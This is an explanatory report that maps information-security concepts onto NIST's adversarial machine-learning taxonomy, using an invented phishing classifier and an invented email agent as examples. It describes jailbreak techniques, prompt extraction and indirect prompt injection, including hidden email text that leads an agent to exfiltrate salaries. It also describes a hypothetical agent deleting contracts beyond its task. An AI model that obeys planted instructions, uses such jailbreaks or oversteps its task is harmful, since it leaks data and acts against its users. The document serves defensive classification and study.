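# Extending information-security risk taxonomies to machine-learning systems

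## Security terms, learned models and two example systems

Information security is the practice of protecting data and the computers and networks that hold it against theft, tampering and disruption. Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a program's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules. The two fields meet when someone can gain by fooling a learned program, as a spammer can with a mail filter or a fraudster with a bank's card checks. Researchers call the study of such attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning (AML). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces these attacks to the statistical, data-based nature of learned systems, which gives attackers routes that traditional software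 does not. Security teams need to know how much of their existing vocabulary for traditional software still applies to learned systems.

### Terms from information security

Suppose a company keeps its salary records in a database behind a login page. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US government's health-emergency office, defines an *asset* as anything that has value to an organisation, such as the salary records. The *threat* entry in NIST's online glossary covers any circumstance or event that could harm the organisation through an information system, such as a former employee who wants to read the records. NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers weaknesses in the system or the procedures around it that a threat source could exploit, such as a login page that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database as a command. An *exploit* is the input or code that uses the weakness,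 in this case a line of text in the name field that makes the database print every salary. A *control* is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a rule that only the payroll clerks' computers can open the login page.

NIST defines *risk* as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The same faulty login page is therefore a high risk on the payroll server but a low risk on a test server with invented salaries.

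Security professionals sort harms by the property that the attacker violates. *Confidentiality* means that only the right people can read the data, and it fails when the former employee sees the salaries. *Integrity* means that data and programs are correct and that nobody has tampered with them, so a clerk who quietly raises her own pay violates it. *Availability* means that people can use the system when they need it, and an attacker violates it by crashing the server on payday. Vassilev and colleagues point out that AML researchers tend to write "privacy" where security professionals write "confidentiality". AML researchers use "privacy" both for leaks of personal data and for the theft of a model's inner workings.

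### What training produces

A spam filter is about the simplest learned program that attackers care about. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, built two from 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had marked as spam or legitimate. Each filter is a *classifier*, a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. *Training* fits the model to the examples by setting its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. Here, training assigned a weight to each of just under 290,000 features, mostly words but also some properties of the message headers. *Inference* means running the trained model on a new input.

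For the simpler of the two filters, of a type that statisticians call naive Bayes, training amounts to counting. The filter scores a message by adding up logarithms:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how much of all mail is spam, and the sum runs over the message's features. A word that appears in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets the weight log 4, about 1.4 in natural logarithms. A word with those proportions reversed gets about −1.4, so the two weights cancel if a message contains both words. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message.

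Neural networks also consist of weights, but they chain many weighted sums together with non-linear steps in between, so no single weight has a meaning as plain as "this word is common in spam". A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeating this prediction. Its input, the *prompt*, is all the text it receives at a given moment, which may include the developer's instructions, a user's question and documents from elsewhere. An *agent* is software that calls a language model repeatedly and uses the outputs to trigger actions through tools such as a web browser or a mail program. NIST puts classifiers under "predictive AI" and language models under "generative AI".

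Unlike these models, the payroll login page runs on instructions that programmers wrote, and a reviewer can compare them with a *specification*, a statement of what the program should do, such as that only a payroll clerk may read the salary table. Where the two disagree, somebody made a mistake. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief on the disclosure of vulnerabilities, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write that after decades of such mistakes, security professionals have come to expect that a programmer will find the oversight and correct it with a fairly simple, local change.

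Nobody can write the corresponding document for a spam filter. If someone could define spam completely and exactly, a programmer could code that definition and the learned filter would be unnecessary. Instead, the developers have labelled examples and the filter's score on other examples that they held back from training. Even if the code that adds up the weights has no bugs, the filter will still pass some spam and block some legitimate invoices. As Lohn and Hoffman put it, data shaped the behaviour rather than a programmer's logic, so there is rarely one faulty line to point to.

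The contrast between ordinary software and learned models is a matter of degree. Plenty of ordinary software also lacks a full written specification, and the web server and database around a model are ordinary software with ordinary bugs. But a programmer can usually explain what a given line is for, and a reviewer can dispute the explanation. When 290,000 weights come from counting, a reviewer has little to dispute, and an attacker can look for inputs on which the weights give the wrong answer.

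### From spam filters to neural networks

Before researchers had a name for the practice, spammers were evading filters by breaking up suspicious words with punctuation and padding their messages with innocent ones. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that essentially all data-mining algorithms of the time assumed that the source of the data does not react to the classifier, whereas spammers change their messages to get past it. They modelled the contest as a game. Changing a message can make it less valuable to the spammer, because a message altered too far no longer sells his product. He therefore looks for the changes that bring the score under the threshold with the least loss of value, and makes them only if he gains more than he loses by getting through. In their experiments, which gave each side complete knowledge of the other, a filter designed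 to anticipate these changes did far better than one trained in the standard way.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could find out merely by submitting messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. Quite a lot, it turned out. For filters that add up weights, they proved that an attacker can find a disguise close to the cheapest possible one with a manageable number of test messages. (For features that are simply present or absent, "close" means at most twice the minimum number of changes.)

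In their tests on the Hotmail filters, an attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, if he chose words common in ordinary text and rare in spam. If he could send test messages, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made the spam more likely to be blocked, probably because so much spam already contained them. The more accurate of the two filters missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter when both wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Yet its most exploitable feature supplied 63% of the shift needed to get a typical blocked message through, against 13% for naive Bayes. The developers could therefore infer little about a filter's resistance to attack from its accuracy on ordinary mail. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests.

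By 2006 there were enough such attacks for somebody to sort them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a taxonomy with three axes, using a detector of network intrusions as their example. *Influence* separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and probe the model or analyse it offline. *Specificity* is a spectrum that runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one input or a few, to indiscriminate ones, where any error will do. *Security violation* is either integrity, meaning that harmful inputs pass as normal, or availability, meaning that the model makes so many errors of both kinds that it becomes useless. Applied to a spam filter, influence and violation combine like this:

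| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Plant mail in the training data so that a later spam message passes | Plant mail in the training data until the filter blocks ordinary messages |
| **Exploratory** | Try out words until a spam message passes | Find messages that the filter gets wrong, and send so many that staff switch it off |

A causative availability attack can succeed with little control over the training data. In experiments by Nelson, who co-wrote the taxonomy, and his colleagues, controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make a spam filter unusable. In a targeted version, an attacker with good information kept a chosen email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

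The third axis does not include confidentiality, although Barreno and colleagues briefly mention that an attack might reveal a learner's internal state. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, adds privacy violations as a third value. It also matches the older terms to the names that most researchers now use: *poisoning* for causative attacks, and *evasion*, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model, for exploratory attacks. The second match is slightly inexact, because Barreno and colleagues' exploratory class also includes probing a model only to learn about it.

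Both spam filters were linear: they added up weights and compared the total with a threshold. It was an open question whether more complicated models would be harder to fool. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, gave a general method for attacking them. Let g(x) be the score that a model gives to a file x, with high scores for malicious files. The attacker starts from a malicious file x₀ and looks for the file with the lowest score among those within a set distance of it:

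minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

The attacker repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the model's score fastest, until the score stops falling. If she cannot see the model, she collects similar data, trains a substitute and attacks that. The substitute's scores are unreliable for files unlike its training data, so the method can also steer the search towards files known to be harmless. Biggio and colleagues tried this on detectors of malicious PDF documents, where the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and found the detectors easy to evade.

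In the same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in image recognition and coined the term *adversarial examples*. They searched for the smallest change r to an image x that made a network f assign a wrong label l of their choice, so that f(x + r) = l. On every network they studied, they succeeded with changes that people could hardly see. One well-known network labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", though it had recognised the originals correctly. A network for handwritten digits misclassified every image altered against it, but still classified about half correctly when heavy random noise left the digits barely readable. Images altered against one digit network also caused 20.3% errors in a smaller one, on which stronger random noise caused none.

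Carry-over of this kind undermines attempts to protect a model by keeping its weights secret. It also suggests that the fault is not specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes that even classifiers with excellent test scores do not learn the concepts that make a label correct. It adds that linear classifiers share the problem, which many readers had blamed on deep networks alone. Biggio and Roli complain that excitement over the image results led people to date the whole field from 2014, and that researchers then rediscovered what the spam work had already shown. Their complaint seems fair given the history above. The image results did establish that the weakness extends to models that perform very well on ordinary inputs, and theoretical work on it continues, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*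 (2026).

### Systems A and B

Two invented systems will serve as test cases for the security concepts. Both belong to the same mid-sized company.

System A is a classifier used to block phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to collect passwords. When an employee opens a web page, the classifier takes in its address, text and layout and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the company's network blocks the page. The users are the employees who browse and the security staff who set the threshold. The assets are the employees' passwords, their access to the legitimate sites they need for work, the model's weights and the data the developers use to retrain it every month.

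Outsiders supply nearly all of System A's input. The phisher writes the whole page, but within limits much like the spammer's, because the page must still look like the bank's to a person and send the password somewhere. The page's address is of limited help because criminals use kits that break into legitimate websites and hide phishing pages inside them, as Biggio and Roli describe. Outside material also arrives more slowly through employees, who report pages that the classifier missed or wrongly blocked. Those reports become labels in the next month's training data. A missed phishing page is an integrity failure in Barreno's sense. If the classifier blocks the company's own bank and half its suppliers, that is an availability failure, and someone will probably turn the classifier off.

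System B is an email assistant. The company pays a provider for access to a language model and runs a program around it that reads incoming mail, searches company files and can send messages in an employee's name. For each task, the program assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, the email and whatever the file search returned. The model's output may be a draft for the employee to read. It may also be a command to search again or to send a message, which makes System B an agent. This design is common. Vassilev and colleagues describe language models that businesses connect to their databases and documents, and others that can browse the web or run commands on a computer.

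System B's users are the employees and the administrators who decide which folders it can search. The assets include the mailboxes, the files and the authority to act, which System A does not have. A message from System B carries an employee's name, and the recipient will treat it as hers. System B could violate any of the three security properties: it could send the salary table to a stranger, promise a customer a false delivery date, or stop answering mail.

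System B's specification is even less precise than System A's. An analyst can look at a web page and say whether it is phishing, but "deal with my mail sensibly" has no list of right answers, and two competent employees would write different replies. System B also takes a wider range of outside input, since anyone who knows an address at the company can send an email, and customers and suppliers wrote some of the documents in the files. All of this text goes into the same prompt as the company's instructions, so a stranger can write part of the material that determines what System B does next.

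## Classifying attacks with NIST's taxonomy

A security team that wants to log an attack on System B, or ask a supplier whether its product resists one, needs a name for the attack that both sides understand. Barreno's three axes date from 2006 and have no category for instructions that a stranger sends in an email. The team can find current names in NIST AI 100-2 E2025, a taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025. Apostol Vassilev of NIST wrote it with Alina Oprea (Northeastern University), Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson (Cisco), Maia Hamin (US AI Safety Institute) and Xander Davies (UK AI Security Institute).

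NIST wrote its taxonomy to give machine-learning researchers and security professionals a common vocabulary, and hoped that later standards and practice guides would build on it. The document is for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and following it is voluntary. NIST mentions more than 11,354 publications on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, but the taxonomy covers only the attacks that researchers have studied most and that currently work. It excludes ordinary cyberattacks and failures that involve no attacker.

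Most attack classes have an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and an index at the front groups the identifiers under a few headings. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides on the new edition, Vassilev (2025) expects the index to help people refer to attacks precisely, companies build products that check compliance, and universities plan courses.

### The five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. (In his slides Vassilev counts four dimensions, because he groups the type of system with the stage.)

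*System type* separates predictive AI, such as System A, from generative AI, such as System B. The distinction is less clear when a language model is used as a classifier. If the company replaced System A's classifier with a language model prompted to judge whether each page was phishing, a phisher could hide a sentence in his page instructing the model to answer no. An analyst could classify this attack as evasion, based on the system's task, or as indirect prompt injection, based on the type of model. Vassilev and colleagues run into the same difficulty. Their section on evading predictive models includes an attack on chatbots, in which a forbidden word drawn in keyboard characters gets past the chatbot's refusals.

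*Stage* is either training or deployment, the period when people use the finished model. Different organisations handle different stages more often with generative AI than with predictive AI. System B's provider first trains a model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the internet (*pre-training*), then adjusts it with a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset (*fine-tuning*). The company connects the fine-tuned model to its mail. An attacker can target any of these organisations or the material that passes between them.

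*Goal* means the property that the attacker wants to break. In an *availability breakdown*, other users can no longer get timely and reliable service from the system. In an *integrity violation*, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended task and produce what he wants instead. This is wider than the traditional meaning of integrity, which concerns tampering. A phisher who gets a page past System A has changed nothing inside it, so checking the company's files for alterations will not reveal the attack.

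A *privacy compromise* is a leak of restricted or proprietary information. The leak may concern the training data, the model's weights or design or, in generative systems, the documents the model can access. If System B sends a competitor the company's price list, NIST calls this a privacy compromise, even though the list contains no personal information. Vassilev and colleagues prefer "privacy" to "confidentiality" because it is the usual heading in AML research.

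They reserve "data confidentiality" for the traditional security property and point out that a model can leak information even when its developers have achieved this. Cryptography can keep the training data secret throughout training, but someone who only queries the finished model may still be able to infer what the data contained, and file-access logs would not reveal it.

The fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, applies only to generative AI. Pre-training gives a general-purpose model many abilities, some of which its developer may not want users to access. A provider might therefore fine-tune the model to refuse requests for malicious code, or tell it to refuse in its standing instructions. An attacker who gets the code anyway has not taken anything secret or interrupted anyone's service, but the code harms whoever it is sent to. A classifier that can only answer "phishing" or "not phishing"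 is much less useful to such an attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues put all misuse in one category, whatever the forbidden output, because attackers bypass the restrictions in much the same ways. Their definition of an integrity violation technically covers these attacks already, since a model that helps when its developer meant it to refuse has failed at its intended task. A separate category is still practical because the provider will want to distinguish a user who abuses the model from an outsider who makes the model act against its user. According to Cisco's account of the changes, the misuse category dates from the previous edition.

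*Capability* means what the attacker can touch. The taxonomy has six capabilities for predictive AI and four for generative AI, with three in common:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some of the training examples | Yes | Yes |
| Model control | Change the model's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Query access | Send inputs to the model and see its outputs | Yes | Yes |
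| Testing data control | Alter the inputs that the model receives in use | Yes | No |
| Source code control | Alter the training code or a library that it relies on | Yes | No |
| Label limit | Supply training examples without choosing their labels | Yes | No |
| Resource control | Change documents, web pages or other material that the model reads in use | No | Yes |

"Label limit" is an odd item in the list because it restricts the attacker. The generative list omits source code control, which is also hard to explain, since language models depend on training code as much as classifiers do.

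The attacker's *knowledge* ranges from white-box to black-box. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's design and the training settings. Vassilev and colleagues also count an attack as white-box if it is *adaptive*, meaning that the attacker knows the defences too and designs the attack around them. Few outsiders know this much, but developers assume an attacker does when they test a system against the worst case. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses it as any customer would. A *gray-box* attacker's knowledge falls in between. For instance, the attacker might know the model's design but not its weights, or have data similar to the training data.

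### Attacks on predictive models

The index gives the predictive attack classes these identifiers, all with the prefix NISTAML:

| Attack class | What the attacker controls | Property | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Inputs in use, or query access alone | Integrity | .022, black-box .025 |
| Availability poisoning | Training data | Availability | .013, clean-label .012 |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | Integrity | .024 |
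| Backdoor poisoning | Training data and inputs in use, or source code | Integrity | .023, clean-label .021 |
| Model poisoning | The model | Availability or integrity | .011 or .026 |
| Energy-latency | Query access | Availability | .014 |
| Model extraction | Query access | Privacy | .031 |
| Reconstruction | Query access | Privacy | .032 |
| Membership inference | Query access | Privacy | .033 |
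| Property inference | Query access | Privacy | .034 |

In *evasion*, a white-box attacker can calculate the best changes to his input, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files. An attacker without the weights has to experiment. If the model returns a score, he can make many small changes and use the resulting scores to estimate the best direction. If it returns only a decision, he can start from an input that already passes and take random steps towards the one he wants to send, keeping each step that still passes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

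The change can be visible. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. People who see the frames or stickers are unlikely to take them for an attack.

A *poisoning* attack interferes with training. *Availability poisoning* makes the model worse at nearly everything, as when Nelson and his colleagues made a spam filter unusable. The attacker sends spam that contains long runs of words from ordinary mail. Staff correctly label it as spam, so P(word | spam) rises for those words, and the filter begins to block legitimate messages. This is also *clean-label* poisoning, since the attacker chose the messages and someone else labelled them. An attacker who can change labels has an easier job, and the simplest method is to mislabel examples (*label flipping*).

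*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answer for only a few chosen inputs. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so the attack is much harder to notice than availability poisoning. In *backdoor poisoning*, the attacker chooses a trigger instead of particular inputs. The first researchers to demonstrate it put a small patch on some training images and gave those images the label they wanted. The trained classifier then assigned that label to any image with the patch. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to influence the training data and later put the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other class of attack that requires both. An attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, for example when a company pays someone else to train its model.

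*Model poisoning* alters the weights directly. Much of the research concerns *federated learning*, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a central server combines their changes. A dishonest participant can submit a harmful change without showing anyone their data. Attackers usually need to control a large share of the participants to ruin the shared model altogether.

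In an *energy-latency attack*, the attacker looks for inputs that defeat the shortcuts hardware and software use to save work. Each answer then takes more time and electricity, and other users wait longer. The attacker needs no access to training.

The four privacy attacks differ in what the attacker learns. *Membership inference* answers a yes-or-no question: was this record in the training data? In a study of people with a rare disease, a yes reveals a diagnosis. In System A's case, a phisher could find out whether the company has already collected his page. One widely used method relies on the fact that training lowers the model's *loss*, a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers, on the examples it trains with. For a classifier that gives probability p to the correct label, a common measure is

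loss = −log p

and the attacker guesses that a page was in the training data if

loss < τ

where τ is the average loss on the training examples. Suppose that τ is 0.05. A page for which System A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, so the attacker guesses yes. At a probability of 0.7 the loss is about 0.36, and he guesses no. The weakness of this method is that an obvious phishing page gets a low loss whether or not the model ever trained on it. More careful attackers therefore train models of their own, some with the page and some without, and check which group's output the real model's output resembles.

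*Reconstruction* recovers the content of a record. The idea comes from published statistics. If a company releases the total pay of ten clerks and later the total for nine of them, anyone can subtract to find the tenth clerk's salary. Attacks on models have the same aim but use harder mathematics and often stronger assumptions. In one, an attacker who already has all the other training examples recovers the remaining one. A related method, *model inversion*, produces something typical of a class, such as an average-looking member, but cannot directly recover individual examples.

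*Property inference* means learning about the training data as a whole. An attacker might want to know what proportion of System A's training pages imitate a particular bank, which would suggest how often other criminals have targeted that bank's customers at the company.

In *model extraction* the attacker wants the model itself. The naive Bayes spam filter would be easy to copy if it returned its score. The attacker could send an empty message, then a message containing one word, and the difference between the two scores would be the weight of that word. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible and that even producing a model with identical behaviour is computationally prohibitive. These results must concern models in general, since the one-word method works on a linear filter. An attacker can also settle for a copy that performs about as well. He can use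 a copy to prepare white-box or gray-box attacks, which is why many attackers extract models.

### Attacks on generative models

Poisoning also works on generative models. If an attacker gets enough bad examples into a language model's training data, a phrase the attacker chooses can act as a backdoor that switches off the model's refusals. Vassilev and colleagues treat two classes of attack as specific to generative AI. Both take place after training, and they differ in who the attacker is.

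In a *direct prompting attack* (.018), the attacker is a user of the system and needs only query access. The attack can be a *direct prompt injection*, which overrides instructions that the developer placed in the same prompt, a *jailbreak*, which aims to bypass restrictions on the output, or both.

Some jailbreaks use inputs that the model understands but that its refusal training didn't cover. It may refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in a rarer language, in Morse code or in Base64, a way of encoding data as text. Others set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. A user can tell the model to start its reply with "Sure", to avoid all words of refusal or to play a character without scruples. Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. With white-box access to a model whose weights are public, they can calculate a string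 of characters that makes it comply, and some of these strings also work on models that outsiders can only query. In another method, one language model writes the attacks, a second receives them and a third judges the results.

Attackers can also use direct prompting to pursue the other goals. A user can ask a chatbot to repeat everything in the conversation to obtain the developer's hidden instructions (*prompt extraction*, .035). For certain models, researchers recovered more than 60% of such instructions with a small fixed set of questions. Users can also get a model to recite training data by giving it the beginning of a passage. Researchers supplied one sentence of a *New York Times* article and extracted further fragments step by step. An agent's user can violate integrity by making the agent misuse its tools, for example by getting it to pass the user's commands to the company's database.

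Model extraction has also partly worked against commercial language models. Researchers used carefully chosen queries to work out the previously unknown width of some models' internal layers. They also recovered the weights of one layer, apart from some ambiguity that queries cannot resolve.

In *indirect prompt injection* (.015), the attacker puts instructions in something he controls that the system will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, and never uses the system himself. The user is often the victim. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to an old flaw in database software, which let a visitor's text become a command on the payroll login page.

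Researchers cited in NIST's taxonomy have tested planted text against all three traditional security goals. The text can break availability by giving the model a long, pointless task to do before it answers, or by telling it not to use its search tool. It can break integrity by making the model summarise a document wrongly, leave out certain sources or recommend a fraudulent product. It can break privacy by making an email assistant forward messages to the attacker, or by making a chatbot coax a user into giving her name and then pass the name on inside a web address. The attacker can hide the text in a part of the page that people do not see, and can also keep it short by having it send the model to a second page with the real instructions. An email might also tell an assistant to send copies of that email to everyone in the address book, which would make it spread like a computer worm.

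### Three attacks on Systems A and B

Suppose a phisher keeps rearranging the layout of his fake bank page until System A lets it through. Another has taken over a dozen employees' accounts. He puts a small green leaf in the corner of some phishing pages and uses the accounts to report those pages as wrongly blocked. His reports become labels, and next month's model learns that a leaf means a safe page. Meanwhile a stranger sends an employee an email with hidden text, which tells System B to find the salary table and send it to an outside address. In NIST's terms:

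| | Rearranged page | Green leaf | Salary email |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System type** | Predictive | Predictive | Generative |
| **Stage** | Deployment | Training, then deployment | Deployment |
| **Goal** | Integrity | Integrity | Privacy |
| **Capability** | Testing data control, query access | Training data control (with labels), testing data control | Resource control |
| **Knowledge** | Black-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
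| **Attack class** | Black-box evasion (.025) | Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Indirect prompt injection (.015) |

The capability row is probably the most useful for the company. The attack in the leaf works only because the phisher can supply labels, so requiring an analyst to check each report before it enters the training data would remove a capability he needs. The phisher with the rearranged page needs to be able to write his own page, and no such rule could prevent that. The company also cannot realistically forbid strangers to send email.

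The knowledge row takes more guesswork to fill in, because a defender can often see from the logs what an attacker touched but seldom what he knew. For the rearranged page, "black-box" is at least plausible. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had calculated anything.

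The salary email also shows that an attack's goal can depend on which effect the analyst considers. System B sent a message that no employee wanted, which violates integrity, and the message disclosed salaries, which compromises privacy. The table lists "privacy" because the stranger wanted the salaries. Vassilev and colleagues accept that an attack can combine the two.

### Where the categories overlap or disagree

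The index of generative attacks has five headings at the same level: availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises, misuse violations and supply chain attacks. The first four describe what the attacker achieves. The fifth describes how the attacker gets in, through a product or material that the victim gets from someone else. If the company downloaded a ready-made classifier for System A and it turned out to contain a backdoor, one analyst could file the case as model poisoning under supply chain (.051) and another as model poisoning under integrity (.026). Both would be right, so a yearly count of incidents by heading would depend on which analyst filed each case.

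The taxonomy's diagrams avoid the problem because they have a circle for each goal and none for the supply chain. The supply chain heading is also narrower than the section on supply chains, since it lists only model poisoning and the section covers poisoned data as well. A company that keeps its own records could note the attack route in a separate field and use the headings only for goals.

Indirect prompt injection causes a different problem because the index gives it the same identifier under availability, integrity and privacy. If an entry contains only "NISTAML.015", the security team can see how the attacker got in but not whether System B stopped working, gave a customer false information or leaked the salaries. Vassilev and colleagues write in the text that the technique serves "at least three" goals, and they appear to put it under misuse too in the diagram of generative attacks.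 Direct prompting has one identifier for all four goals. The team can work around this by recording the goal alongside the technique, for example .03 with .015 for the salary email. A more specific identifier, .039, covers leaks from resources connected to the model and would fit that email even better.

The index, diagram and text also contradict each other in places. The diagram of generative attacks includes model extraction, and the text describes it for language models, but the index lists it only under predictive AI. Membership inference is in the generative index but missing from the diagram. The index lists only prompt injection under misuse, while the diagram adds poisoning and *fine-tuning circumvention*, in which someone with control of a model trains away its refusals. Two identifiers for attacks on availability through indirect prompt injection (.016 and .017) appear in the text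 but not in the index. The index assigns identifier .037 to "training data attacks" under privacy, but the text uses it for a paragraph about poisoning, which mostly threatens integrity and availability.

Most of these look like editing slips, and a reader who knows the attack classes can work around them. They matter more for the compliance products that Vassilev has in mind. A supplier who built a checklist for language models from the generative index alone would omit model extraction and the attack that gives System B an endless task.

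Since 3 June 2025, NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried a note about an unspecified error in the index, on page x, which NIST may correct in a later revision. Page x contains the predictive index and the first few lines of the generative one. The missing entry for model extraction would belong among the privacy attacks on page xi, so the note is probably about something else.

### Earlier and later editions

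The taxonomy began as a draft that NIST (2019) released for comment that October. In March 2023 NIST replaced it with the first draft of AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues. The final version of that edition, numbered E2023, came out in January 2024. NIST announced that for the March 2025 edition the team had reorganised the section on generative AI to reflect how businesses were using the technology, and had added the index. A corrected file followed on 1 April 2025 with updated author affiliations and better descriptions of the figures for readers who cannot see them.

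NIST then planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the next version took about twenty months and is still a draft. NIST (2026) published it for comment on 9 November 2026 as SP 2400-102 E2026, with a focus on attacks against agents and a new index for them. NIST's record for this successor to Vassilev and colleagues names Maia Hamin as its author, and the abstract describes the same basic arrangement by learning method, stage, goal, capability and knowledge. The draft uses "SI" instead of "AI" throughout. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents.

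The comment period runs until 18 December 2026, and NIST may still change the draft. E2025 therefore remains the latest final edition. A company that starts using the identifiers now should write the edition next to them.

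## Finding the risks that NIST's taxonomy leaves out

Suppose an employee asks System B to tidy a shared folder, and it deletes forty signed contracts that she never mentioned. NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover this event, because the four goals it lists are all attackers' goals and nobody attacked System B. Vassilev and colleagues explain why they left out some risks. Other risks are missing without comment, and a security team may notice them only when it has an incident to classify.

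### What NIST excludes on purpose

The largest exclusion is attacks on the computers and networks that a model runs on. Vassilev and colleagues accept that many AI systems are open to such attacks but leave them to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. If a thief uses an administrator's stolen password to rewrite System B's standing instructions, the team needs another taxonomy to classify the attack.

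The line between attacks on a model and attacks on the machine running it is not entirely clear in NIST's taxonomy. Under model extraction, the taxonomy includes attacks that recovered simple neural networks from the hardware's electromagnetic signals, and others that used Rowhammer, a technique for disturbing memory chips. These attacks exploit the machine, but they count because the attacker is after the model. Copying the weights file from a badly protected server would get the attacker the same thing more easily, but presumably would not count.

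Dishonest insiders are also hard to place in the taxonomy. An administrator of System B could let it search the payroll folder and then ask it for everyone's salary. Vassilev and colleagues put cybersecurity and insider threats in a box labelled "Not Shown" in their diagram of a model's development and release.

NIST's taxonomy also excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and gives inaccuracy as an example. If System B promises a customer a false delivery date, the taxonomy covers the error if a stranger's email caused it, but not if the model made the date up. The customer loses the same amount either way, and the company may not know which happened when it receives the complaint.

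The taxonomy doesn't recommend a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that an organisation is willing to accept, because the right level depends on the application. It also "deliberately leaves aside" the question of how organisations should make decisions about developing and using AI, given the attacks and the limits of the defences. The company could therefore classify the salary email correctly in every row and still not know whether to let System B send messages without an employee's approval.

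Vassilev and colleagues offer some help with that decision. They refer readers to NIST's risk profile for generative AI and to NIST AI 800-1, a draft guide for model developers on preventing misuse. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. They conclude that organisations that trust models in high-stakes settings may need to do more than test them against attacks.

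The last stated exclusion is the distinction between kinds of misuse, all of which the taxonomy puts in a single category. The log would have the same entry for an employee who gets System B to write an insulting limerick and one who gets it to write malicious code. It would be little help to a manager deciding which case to handle when she has time for only one.

### What else is missing

None of the attack classes has a value for either part of risk, likelihood or severity. The capabilities give a rough idea of how many people could attempt an attack, since far more people can send an email than can alter a provider's training code. But they don't show how many are trying or what a success would cost this company. (Severity scores for individual flaws do exist, and have problems of their own.)

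NIST's March 2025 taxonomy covers agents in a two-paragraph section and one item in a list of common practices. In both places, Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker who controls some of an agent's input may be able to hijack the agent, then run code or take data from its environment. They add that security research on agents was still at an early stage. The draft successor has a separate index for agents.

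The taxonomy's limited coverage of agents matters because the goals were written with a model in mind. An availability breakdown, for instance, is a loss of service from the system itself. Suppose a stranger's email makes System B delete the company's customer files. System B still works and answers the next request on time. An analyst could record an integrity violation, since System B did something it was not meant to do, but the company has lost the availability of its files. In ordinary information security, this would count as a loss of availability, because the files are an asset like any other.

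No class covers an agent that goes beyond its task unprompted, as System B did with the contracts. Despite its name, the index entry "Misaligned Outputs" (.027) does not fit, because it falls under integrity violations for generative AI, and the taxonomy defines an integrity violation as requiring an attacker who interferes with the system. An analyst who used this identifier would be recording an attack that did not take place.

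### Catalogues that follow the attacker

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. ATLAS lists *tactics* (the attacker's aims at each step), *techniques* (ways of achieving those aims), *mitigations* (measures against the techniques), and case studies of incidents and exercises.

NIST's taxonomy classifies the salary email as one attack with one set of properties, whereas ATLAS divides it into three steps. The first is prompt injection, which gets the stranger's instructions into the model. In the second, System B looks up the salary table. This fits MITRE's *Data from AI Services*, a technique in which attackers collect sensitive information through an organisation's own AI services. MITRE notes that agents may have access to sources that their users cannot open directly. In the third step, System B sends the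 table out. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes this step, in which the attacker uses an agent's tool to send the data to an inbox, document or server he controls.

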